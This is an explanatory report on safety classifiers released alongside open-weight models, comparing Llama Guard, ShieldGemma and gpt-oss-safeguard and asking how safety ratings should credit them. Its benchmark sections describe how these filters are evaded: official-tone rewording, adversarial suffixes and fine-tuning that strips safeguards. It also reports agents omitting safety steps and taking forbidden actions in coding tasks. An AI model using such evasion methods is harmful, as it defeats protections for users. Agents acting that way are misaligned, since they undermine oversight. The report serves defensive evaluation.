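# How safety ratings should credit classifiers and safety tools released with open-weight AI models

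## What does a developer release when it publishes a safety classifier with open weights?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a program that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under a stated policy. Most recent ones are language models trained to produce a short verdict instead of a chatbot's answer. Since late 2023, several companies that publish AI models for anyone to download, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, have also published classifiers. Whoever runs a model can use a classifier with it to catch dangerous requests and harmful replies, or can leave it out. Organisations that rate AI developers on safety have to decide how much credit to give for releasing a classifier, which depends heavily on who runs the classifier and with which models.

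### Weights, deployers and two places to put a safeguard

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what text the model produces for a given input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to them, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. For example, Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters (another word for weights) and can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. On the day of release, seven hosting companies offered the model over the internet, and four other platforms offered the weights for download.

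A deployer is any person or organisation that runs a model, for itself or as a service to others. This includes the hosting companies as well as a hobbyist with two desktop computers. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that mapped the chain of actors around open models, described a group that builds the models into products, "potentially with additional safety and capability enhancements". Nobody obliges that group to add any enhancements.

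Safeguards can be in two places. A model-level safeguard is in the weights themselves. Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, has several. Meta lists them in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card (the documentation that accompanies a download). Meta trained the model on curated examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) to discourage policy violations. It also added synthetic training data about handling private information. Some developers start earlier and remove hazardous material from the data before training. Everyone who downloads the model receives these protections, but can then modify the weights.

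A system-level safeguard operates outside the model, for example by filtering its inputs or outputs, and is absent unless a deployer installs it. Safety classifiers are system-level safeguards, even though some, such as Llama Guard, are also released as open weights. The classifier's weights come in a separate file, and the main model runs just as well without them.

### One request, with a classifier and without

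Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model and has installed Llama Guard, Meta's classifier. A user asks the chatbot how to build an illegal weapon. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treated the checking of prompts and the checking of responses as separate tasks, on the ground that users mostly ask for help and AI systems mostly provide it. A service that performs both checks handles the request like this:

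1. The company's software sends the user's message to Llama Guard before the main model receives it. The classifier returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a code for the category of violation. Illegal weapons have a category of their own.
2. On "unsafe", the software shows the user a stock refusal and the request ends there. On "safe", it forwards the message to the main model.
3. The main model generates a reply. Its own training may produce a refusal at this point, even if the classifier let the message through.
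4. The software sends the conversation back to Llama Guard, reply included, with an instruction to classify the model's turn this time. The second verdict determines whether the user gets the reply or the stock refusal.

The response check is meant to catch harmful answers to prompts that look innocent. A deployer doesn't have to run both the prompt check and the response check. NVIDIA's site describes Llama Guard 4 as usable for input filtering, output filtering or both.

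In this sequence, the classifier only produces a label, and the company's code does the blocking based on that label. The company could instead log the label, pass it to a human reviewer, discard it, or enforce only some categories.

A user can also put the same request to a copy of Muse Glimmer on a home computer. Following Meta's model card, the user runs one command to install a program for running models and a second to download the weights and start a local server with a chat page. The user types the question into the page, the model generates a reply, and the page displays it. Only the third of the four steps above remains, so the refusal training in the weights is the only protection. The user did not have to disable a filter or break into anything, because the instructions do not include a filter.

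Adding a safety classifier takes some effort and some memory. Meta says the most compact build of Muse Glimmer, with image input and a component that speeds up generation, takes up about 20 gigabytes, and intends it for graphics cards with 24. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face (2025). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it needs another 6 gigabytes, so the two don't fit on the card together. The user would have to drop a component, buy a bigger card or pick a smaller classifier. Smaller classifiers exist, so this is only an inconvenience, but the user may see no reason to bother.

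### What changes when the developer keeps the weights

The developer of a closed model runs the filters itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights and infrastructure of their most advanced models under their own control, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes. Every request therefore passes through whatever checks the developer runs on its servers. Users can try to trick those checks but cannot remove them, because they have no copy of the model to run elsewhere.

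*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the safeguards OpenAI runs on its own products. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first flag relevant content, and a slower model named Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed set of categories. For image generation and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner checks outputs as they are being generated and blocks unsafe ones. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI pays this large running cost on behalf of every user, but a deployer who wants something similar around an open-weight model has to pay for it separately.

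Hosted open-weight models are an intermediate case. A hosting company's customers cannot switch off its filters either. But the host, not the developer, decides whether to have filters, and customers who dislike them can download the weights instead.

Meta has released Muse Spark both as a closed model and with open weights. In April 2026 it offered the closed model inside its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) credits "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" with reducing catastrophic risks to a level acceptable for release in that assistant. Six months later Meta published the weights of a version of the model. Safeguards that run on Meta's servers are not included in the download, and Meta wrote that open weights carry their own considerations and that Muse Spark Open "has additional safety post-training for that reason". (Post-training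 is the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour.) This suggests that Meta used the extra training to make up for some of the safeguards it could no longer run outside the model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta was keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

### The releases from 2023 to 2026

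Before Llama Guard, a deployer who wanted a ready-made filter could use Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service or Microsoft's Azure over the internet. Inan and colleagues objected that each service enforced a fixed policy, that none distinguished the user's side of a conversation from the AI's, and that customers could not retrain them for their own purposes. So in December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a classifier that people could download and adapt. They built it from the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of July 2023, partly to keep running costs low.

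Meta released the second and third versions of Llama Guard in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025. The fourth version handles images as well as text, and according to Hugging Face, Meta released two smaller models named Llama Prompt Guard 2 alongside it. Meta's *Llama Protections*, the web page that gathers these tools, recommends "thorough checking and filtering of all inputs to and outputs from LLMs" and adds that no single guardrail catches every risk. According to ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, an outside summary of the Llama 4 model card, Meta states in the card that Llama 4 is not designed for standalone deployment and recommends Llama Guard among the tools to use with it.

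In 2024 Google similarly built ShieldGemma on its open-weight model Gemma 2, in several sizes starting at 2 billion parameters. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* lists its targets as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. ShieldGemma 2 came out in March 2025, on the same day as Gemma 3. According to Google's *Safer and Multimodal*, it checks images for sexual content, dangerous content and violence. The original checked text, so ShieldGemma 2 does not replace it. Later in 2025 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes.

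In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. The licence does not require deployers to run a filter, and Google's *Gemma 4* promotes it as giving users "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". The release includes both "pre-trained" and instruction-tuned variants, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. Pre-trained variants have not gone through the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a deployer who picks one also starts with less protection in the weights.

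Meta's open releases of 2026 differ from its Llama releases. The Muse Glimmer card strongly recommends that deployers run the model inside a larger system "with additional guardrails as required or appropriate", but Meta did not release a safety classifier with it. The card lists everything Meta released: the full weights, two compressed versions, the component that speeds up generation, and an image encoder. Deployers who take the advice must get guardrails elsewhere, perhaps from Meta's older Llama Guard. That may be a small matter for a company with a safety team, but it matters more for the home users at whom Meta aimed the model. The compressed version alone had about 137,000 downloads in a single month. Meta's October announcement of Muse Spark Open stresses the extra safety training, does not mention a classifier, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

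### A filter for chatbots or a tool for moderating anything

Classifiers are commonly described as released "alongside" open-weight models, sometimes even when the two come out weeks apart. OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October, twelve weeks later. People who downloaded gpt-oss in August could send their text to OpenAI's hosted moderation service, but they needed another company's filter if they wanted to run one on their own machines.

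OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also has a broader purpose than Llama Guard, which Meta designed for conversations between a person and an AI system and released with six predefined categories of harm. OpenAI offered gpt-oss-safeguard for content of any origin. Its announcement gives the examples of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews, neither of which has to involve a chatbot. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, the announcement from ROOST, OpenAI's nonprofit partner in the release, likewise presents the model as help with managing online platforms, under the slogan "bring your own policy". The deployer supplies both the policy and the content to check against it. Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard therefore does not have a working filter until they have written or borrowed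 a policy and connected the model's verdicts to something that acts on them.

The contrast is limited, because all of these text classifiers can also check output from other developers' models. Llama Guard can check replies from Gemma, and gpt-oss-safeguard can check replies from Muse Glimmer. Google describes ShieldGemma as built on Gemma 2, but that does not limit which models it can guard. Whether a classifier is part of a particular model's release depends mostly on whether the developer had it ready on release day, wrote its categories to suit the harms the model could cause, and told deployers to run the two together. By that standard, Meta's guidance for Llama 4 describes the model and its classifier as something close to a single system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is closer to a separate product. It is useful, but we can infer little from its existence about how anyone runs gpt-oss.

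### Why this is awkward for a rating

Safety raters score developers using a rubric, a set of written criteria and weights, and give credit, meaning points, for particular practices. For most practices, the company that earns the points also provides the protection. If OpenAI runs good filters on ChatGPT, OpenAI deserves the credit and ChatGPT's users get the benefit. Refusal training in an open-weight model fits this pattern a little less well, since a downloader may remove it, but the developer did put it into every copy.

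Publishing a classifier separates the roles of developer and deployer. OpenAI writes that developers decide "how, if at all," to use the classifier's conclusions, but by "developers" it means the people building applications, who are deployers. The rubric scores OpenAI, while the protection depends on the adoption rate, which is the share of deployed copies or services that run the classifier. That rate is determined by thousands of deployers whom the rating does not cover.

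Two companies could release equally capable open-weight models, one with an excellent classifier that hardly anyone installs and the other with no classifier. If most services running the second company's model use Llama Guard, that model reaches the public with more filtering, but a rubric that gives points for releasing a classifier will still rank the first company higher.

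## How do Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard reach a verdict, and how often are they right?

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard differ in where their rules come from and what they output. These differences determine how far a deployer can tune the classifier and how much compute each check takes.

### Llama Guard: a list of hazards and a one-word answer

For each check, the deployer's software assembles a prompt for Llama Guard. In Inan and colleagues' design, the prompt contains a numbered list of hazard categories describing what is safe and unsafe in each, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, the conversation, and the required output format. Llama Guard then generates its verdict like any other language model, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, starting with "safe" or "unsafe".

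Deployers can get a score as well as a one-word answer. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. If a message scores 0.3, software that picks the more likely word lets it through, but a homework helper for children could set its threshold at 0.2 and block it. A deployer who cares about only one hazard can include only that category in the prompt to get a score for it.

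Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to provoke bad behaviour from models, labelled 13,997 prompts and the responses to them. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on three quarters of these. They also altered some training examples so that the model would rely on the list of categories in its prompt. In some examples they removed categories that the example did not violate, and in others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A deployer who deletes the category for regulated drugs should therefore get a classifier that ignores drugs.

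Llama Guard takes little compute to run compared with other language models. The original has 7 billion parameters, and a "safe" verdict is one token long, so nearly all the compute goes into processing the prompt.

### ShieldGemma: one policy at a time, and a score

ShieldGemma's prompt contains a single policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the user's message or the chatbot's reply violates it. The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, advise deployers to use only the probabilities of those two tokens and to ignore any text the model might go on to write. They convert the probabilities into a score like this:

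$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

LL(Yes) is the log likelihood of "Yes", the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, and exp undoes the logarithm. T and α are settings, and raising either one pulls scores towards one half. Zeng and colleagues used T = 1 and α = 0 in their tests, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 would lower it to 0.70.

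For an overall verdict, Zeng and colleagues took the highest score across all the policies. Scoring each policy separately lets the deployer set a different threshold for each harm, but checking a message against four policies takes four runs of the model.

Most of ShieldGemma's training data came from other language models. Google's Gemini generated adversarial and harmless messages in English on a wide range of topics, and an algorithm then selected the examples that were hardest for an earlier Gemma model to classify. Three human raters labelled each example, and the majority label was used. The training set had about 10,500 examples, the same number as Llama Guard's.

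### gpt-oss-safeguard: the deployer's policy, with reasoning

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the deployer's policy and the content to judge, then generates a chain of reasoning about how the policy applies, followed by a label. OpenAI developed this method for Safety Reasoner, a model it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. To change the rules gpt-oss-safeguard applies, the deployer edits the policy text. A conventional classifier isn't given a policy and learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing them requires new labels and retraining.

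With gpt-oss-safeguard, however, the deployer cannot adjust a score threshold to make the classifier more or less strict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software wrapper that leaves the score field empty because the model outputs a discrete verdict instead of a calibrated probability. A deployer who finds the classifier too strict has to reword the policy and test it again. The wrapper also treats any answer it cannot parse as a violation, which is cautious but adds false alarms.

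A deployer can read the reasoning to see why a message got its label, which helps with debugging a policy, but it is not a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worthwhile for more complex risks. Few deployers have that many examples, and a small company with an open-weight chatbot almost certainly doesn't. OpenAI also says that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI therefore screens content with small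 classifiers first, and sometimes runs the slower reasoning model in the background while the user already sees the output, so that it can still intervene later.

gpt-oss-safeguard needs considerable hardware. According to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for any one token, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active, and OpenAI recommends it to deployers who need quick answers. Even the smaller version may have to write a paragraph of reasoning to reach a verdict that Llama Guard gives in one word.

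### The developers' own results

The test results below use five measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across all thresholds for flagging an item. A perfect score is 1 for both F1 and AUPRC.

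Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses on the quarter of the data that Meta held back for testing. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 86.4% of the harmful prompts, and 88.0% of its flags were right. Inan and colleagues measured lower AUPRCs on other people's test sets, with 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation set (1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's categories) and 0.626 on ToxicChat (about 10,000 real prompts to a chatbot). Putting OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples of each into the prompt raised the score on OpenAI's set to 0.872. A classifier tends to score best on the policy it was trained for, and a deployer's own policy will usually differ.

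All three classifiers have F1 scores on these two public sets:

| Classifier | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023, 7B) | 0.758 | 0.616 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.829 | 0.799 |

The top two rows come from Zeng and colleagues and the bottom row from OpenAI. The ranking is probably right, but the gaps between scores are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues reported the F1 at whichever threshold gave the best result on each test set, and a deployer can't know that threshold in advance. OpenAI tested its classifier with its internal policies on a dataset it created and labelled itself.

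OpenAI also ran a harder internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and must match the expert label on every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of inputs and the smaller for 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses only internally, reached 52.2%. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%, so the extra training helped a good deal. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 model with reasoning scored 43.2%, below both safeguard models.

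### Easy tests and hard ones

Several research teams compared guard models in 2025 and 2026. Most had also built a rival classifier, which tends to score highest in their own comparisons. Their figures for other classifiers are more trustworthy because they had less reason to favour one over another, though their choice of test set can still bias the results.

Scores depend heavily on how blunt the harmful requests are, and a single score can give a misleading impression of a tool. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and three other classifiers each caught 99% of the 100 plainly harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. On English prompts from a red-teaming collection called Aya, Llama Guard 3 caught 62.3%, while WildGuard, another open classifier, caught 90.9% and the smallest Qwen3Guard caught 90.7%. Yet on OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard 3 had the best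 F1 of the five classifiers compared, at 0.79.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper about an AI chip that also presents two guard models, has the broadest comparison, covering 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. On English prompts, Llama Guard 4, the newest version, had an F1 of 0.758, compared with 0.863 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.899 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which is a third the size of Llama Guard 4. On OpenAI's moderation set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.785, a little below the 0.829 OpenAI reported. The wording of the policy in the prompt might explain the difference.

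The *Exstill* comparison also measures false alarms on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of these prompts. A deployer's overall false positive rate should be lower because ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, though a service for nurses, locksmiths or crime novelists would get many.

### Other languages and adversarial wording

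Meta trained the first Llama Guard almost entirely on English and did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. Later versions improved on this. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports SimpleSafetyTests results in six languages. The scores match F1 on a test with only harmful items, so they can be converted back into counts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 98 of the 100 prompts in English and 91 in Bengali, while the 1-billion-parameter version caught 98 in English and 61 in Bengali. ShieldGemma's smallest version caught 52 in English and 35 in Bengali, and its 9-billion-parameter version caught 83 and 74. On this evidence, the small classifiers that fit beside a main model on a home computer lose the most accuracy outside English.

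Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *BabelSafe*, which covers 13 language settings. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources and had language models write requests that broke those rules. They then rewrote the requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, added local institutions and customs, and finally appended adversarial suffixes, text that an automated search optimised to get past guard models. They also tested harmful replies from a chatbot, many of them borderline. The table shows the share of harmful items that each classifier caught.

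| Classifier | Plain requests | Rewritten as professional enquiries | Rewritten, with adversarial suffix | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% | 72% | 43% | 44% |

The test behind these figures favors gpt-oss-safeguard over Llama Guard. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the exact rule at stake with each item, because it can use one, but a real deployer does not know in advance which rule a message might break. The regulations also include obligations about how companies develop and deploy AI, which fall outside the ordinary hazard categories that Llama Guard checks. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels only 81.6% of the time. On six older multilingual benchmarks the gap was much narrower, with an average F1 of 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b,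 0.60 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.55 for Llama Guard 4.

The drop from the first column to the second is harder to excuse. Rewriting requests in an official tone cut the share of violations Llama Guard 3 caught from a third to almost none, though the underlying rules were the same. The adversarial suffix cut gpt-oss-safeguard's recall from 72% to 43%, even with the right rule in the prompt. On the plain requests, gpt-oss-safeguard also wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items, compared with 3% and 4% for the Llama Guards. Each harmless item was a close copy of a harmful one with the intent reversed.

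ShieldGemma also does poorly on unfamiliar rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) evaluated it on a test set built from the EU AI Act, where the 2-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 0.000, meaning it caught practically no violations. The 9-billion version had an average F1 of 0.117. Google trained ShieldGemma to detect things like harassment and hate speech, so these results mostly show that a classifier with fixed categories is of little use outside them.

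### Policies with many rules

gpt-oss-safeguard's main selling point is that deployers can supply their own policy, so it matters how well the model follows a realistic one. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations of about 13 turns each. It pairs every conversation with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest has about 16 independent rules. The next has about 29, including exceptions and conditions that let one rule cancel or tighten another. The hardest has 33 rules written in invented terminology, to keep the model from falling back on what it has already learned to treat as harmful. The model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually around six.

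The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the list of violations exactly right in 38.6% of cases with the easiest policies, 2.0% with exceptions and conditions, and 0.2% with the invented terms. GPT-5.5, the best general model by average score, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. This standard is very strict, since a filter that finds five out of six violations fails it but still gives deployers a reason to block the message, which would satisfy most of them. But the sharp drop when policies include exceptions and conditions is a warning, because real policies contain many exceptions.

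Zhang and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which is to give gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, along with any exceptions to it. This raised its exact matches on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model seems to handle individual rules but make mistakes when it has to combine them. Because this method needs one run per rule, a 29-rule policy would take roughly 29 runs of a model that is already slow.

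### Agents' actions

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software, so the harm may lie in its actions rather than its text. Classifiers designed for chat are bad at detecting such harm. In *StepGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 judged complete records of agents' work on three benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 46.5%, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and its F1 was 0.157. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, reached 83.0% and 0.844. When Llama Guard judged single steps, its F1 was 0.823 on one benchmark and 0.261 on another.

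Agents can also cause harm by omitting a safety step, such as deleting a secret key after using it for a task. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding tasks completed by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and found omitted safety steps in 56.9% of them and forbidden actions in 30.0%. The paper also tested whether 14 models could list the omitted steps in 240 records of agents' work, half of which had no omissions. The best model found 49% of the omissions. A filter that checks each message for bad content isn't designed to detect a missing step.

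### Do the categories cover biological weapons?

Llama Guard's categories include biological weapons, but only as one item in a long list. In the original version, the category for guns and illegal weapons lists biological agents alongside explosives and chemical weapons. Only 166 of the 13,997 labelled prompts fell into that category, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning, and it is unclear how many of the 166 concerned biology. ShieldGemma's category for dangerous content covers firearms, explosive devices, terrorism and instructions for suicide. Its other five categories are sexual content, hate speech, harassment, violence and profanity.

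What gpt-oss-safeguard covers depends on the policy its deployer writes. A deployer could write a detailed policy on dangerous pathogens, but it is uncertain whether the model could apply it. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it kept its earlier estimate of how dangerous the gpt-oss models could become in the worst case. That is reassuring about releasing the classifier, but it also means the classifier got no extra training for judging technical biology.

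Classifiers can miss harmful requests that use technical terms, even in finance. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help misrepresenting finances, but a classifier that doesn't know the term won't recognize the request as harmful. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on financial, medical and legal vocabulary, and it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses in those fields. A general classifier could also miss a harmful request that uses the technical language of someone with laboratory training.

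The published scores mainly measure how well these tools catch ordinary harmful content. OpenAI's moderation set covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and ToxicChat covers toxicity. The ten domains of *SafePyramid* include fraud, privacy and critical infrastructure but not weapons. A rater can therefore learn very little from these scores about recall on requests that could contribute to mass casualties, which is the figure most needed for a rating concerned with catastrophic risk.

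### Why most flags can be wrong

Test sets usually contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, but real traffic doesn't, so a deployer's experience will differ from the test results. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Both figures would be respectable in the comparisons above.

- Of the 100 harmful requests, the classifier flags 90 and misses 10.
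- Of the 9,900 harmless requests, it flags 5%, which is 495.
- It raises 585 flags in total, and 90/585, or about 15%, are right.

The classifier blocks nine out of ten harmful requests, but it also blocks five or six harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

The same arithmetic applies to Llama Guard. About 48% of Meta's labelled prompts were harmful, so the published recall of 86.4% and precision of 88.0% imply a false positive rate of about 11%. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 7%. Everyday harmless prompts are probably easier to judge than the ones in Meta's dataset, so precision in real use may well be higher than 7%, but it would still be far below 88%.

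Flags are much less reliable for rare and severe harms. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a biological weapon, a classifier with the same 90% recall and 5% false positive rate would be right about once in every 5,600 flags. No deployer could block or review requests on that basis. OpenAI's arrangement of a fast classifier followed by a slow one can reduce the number of false flags. In the example with 10,000 requests, suppose a second classifier with the same error rates checks the 585 flagged requests. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 81 harmful and 25 harmless requests would remain flagged, so roughly three quarters of the flags would be right. In practice, two classifiers will often make mistakes on the same messages, so the gain would be smaller, and the deployer has to pay for and maintain both.

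A deployer with a single classifier has simpler options. It can raise the threshold, switch off the categories that cause the most trouble, log flags without acting on them, or remove the classifier. Zeng and colleagues warn that ShieldGemma may be too conservative and recommend that deployers adjust the thresholds. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate from 5% to 1% and recall from 90% to 70%, wrong refusals would fall from 495 to 99, and the share of correct flags would rise to 41%. The deployer would immediately see fewer complaints and lose fewer customers. It would probably not notice the 20 additional harmful requests that got through, because the people who sent them would have no reason to complain.

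<!-- Note for the editor: this section does not use the NVIDIA page (S12). It reproduces the Llama Guard 4 card that was refused as "not to be used or sought elsewhere", and the decision on whether it may stand is still open. The section therefore leaves out how Llama Guard 4 was pruned from Llama 4 Scout, its list of categories and Meta's in-house results for it. Section 1 cites the same page once. -->

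## Whom does a classifier protect if deployers can leave it out?

A company that loosens or removes its classifier exposes its customers to more harmful replies and makes it easier for abusive customers to misuse its service. The change doesn't affect someone who runs a separate copy of the same model at home. A classifier's protection therefore depends on who controls the copy and what the user wants from it. Most situations fall into four cases: a malicious user with a private copy, a malicious user of someone else's service, an unsophisticated user who changes no settings, and an ordinary user who is harmed by accident.

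### What the classifier does in each case

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware to get help with a crime is both the user and the deployer. A classifier such as Llama Guard does not stop them, because they never download it. Some people go further and remove a model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

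The same person might use a hosted service instead, since the largest models need expensive hardware, and then the host controls the filter. If the host checks prompts and replies, the user has to get past those checks, and the host can close the account of someone who keeps trying. The user can still reword requests until they pass, which worked well against Llama Guard 3 in the *BabelSafe* tests. The user can also switch hosts. Seven companies hosted Muse Spark Open on its first day, so a user blocked by one could try the other six. A filter at one host stops a persistent attacker only if the other hosts have filters about as good and the attacker can't run the model privately. It works better against people who give up after one refusal.

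Publishing a classifier may also help attackers, who can download it and practise against it before sending anything to the service. In Fortune (2025), Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, accepted that sharing defences may bring "short-term pain" but argued that it makes them robust in the long term. He thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own main models low, and pointed to the experts who continually test those models' guardrails. A small company running an off-the-shelf copy of gpt-oss-safeguard is unlikely to have such experts, so it could stay vulnerable for a long time.

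An unsophisticated user who changes no settings gets whatever the default setup provides. A chatbot app may come with a filter, but someone who follows Meta's instructions for Muse Glimmer gets a chat page without one, and has probably never heard of Llama Guard. Adding a classifier to a home setup takes more skill than going without, so a lack of skill keeps a filter in place only if someone else installed it. Black Forest Labs does supply filters with its image generator FLUX.1 Kontext. According to the model card, which NVIDIA reproduces in its documentation, the repository for the open version includes filters for illegal or infringing content. If those filters run by default, a casual user would have to find them to remove them.

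Accidental harm to ordinary users is the easiest kind for a classifier to prevent. Suppose a person in distress asks a support chatbot a vague question, and the model drafts a reply that encourages self-harm. The user, the deployer and the developer all want that reply blocked. Nobody is trying to disguise harmful content from the classifier, so its results on ordinary test sets are more likely to hold in deployment.

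Only some incidents involve the kind of content that classifiers detect, though. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. An incident could fall into several categories. About half (50.3%) involved unreliable systems, 32.4% involved harmful, biased or inappropriate output, 30.9% involved irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a system's output without human oversight, and 27.7% involved malicious use. A safety classifier can help with harmful output and some malicious use. It won't stop a self-driving car from running a red light, one of the paper's examples of unreliability, and it isn't designed to flag a polite but wrong medical answer. The database covers every kind of AI, so the shares for open-weight language models could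 be quite different.

A filter can also harm ordinary users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that early versions of Google's Perspective rated comments as more toxic if they contained words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in the abusive examples it had learned from. Other researchers found that Perspective flagged too much in German. A support service for gay teenagers that relied on such a filter could have blocked many of the people it was meant for.

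### "Trivially disabled", but by whom?

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The paper sets out a toolkit for developers who release weights. The toolkit has three parts: model-based safeguards, which are in the weights; "scaffolding", which includes classifiers and which developers release alongside the model; and procedures such as audits and staged release.

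The Institute's researchers write that these external safeguards can be "trivially disabled", but consider them useful against accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, and as tools that downstream developers can build into products. They rank two techniques in the toolkit among the most important: curating the training data, and audits with full access to the model. They describe their ratings as best guesses.

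Their claims about accidents and unsophisticated misuse match the cases above, provided a deployer has installed the filter. Giving downstream developers something to build on is a less direct benefit, because it protects nobody until they build on it.

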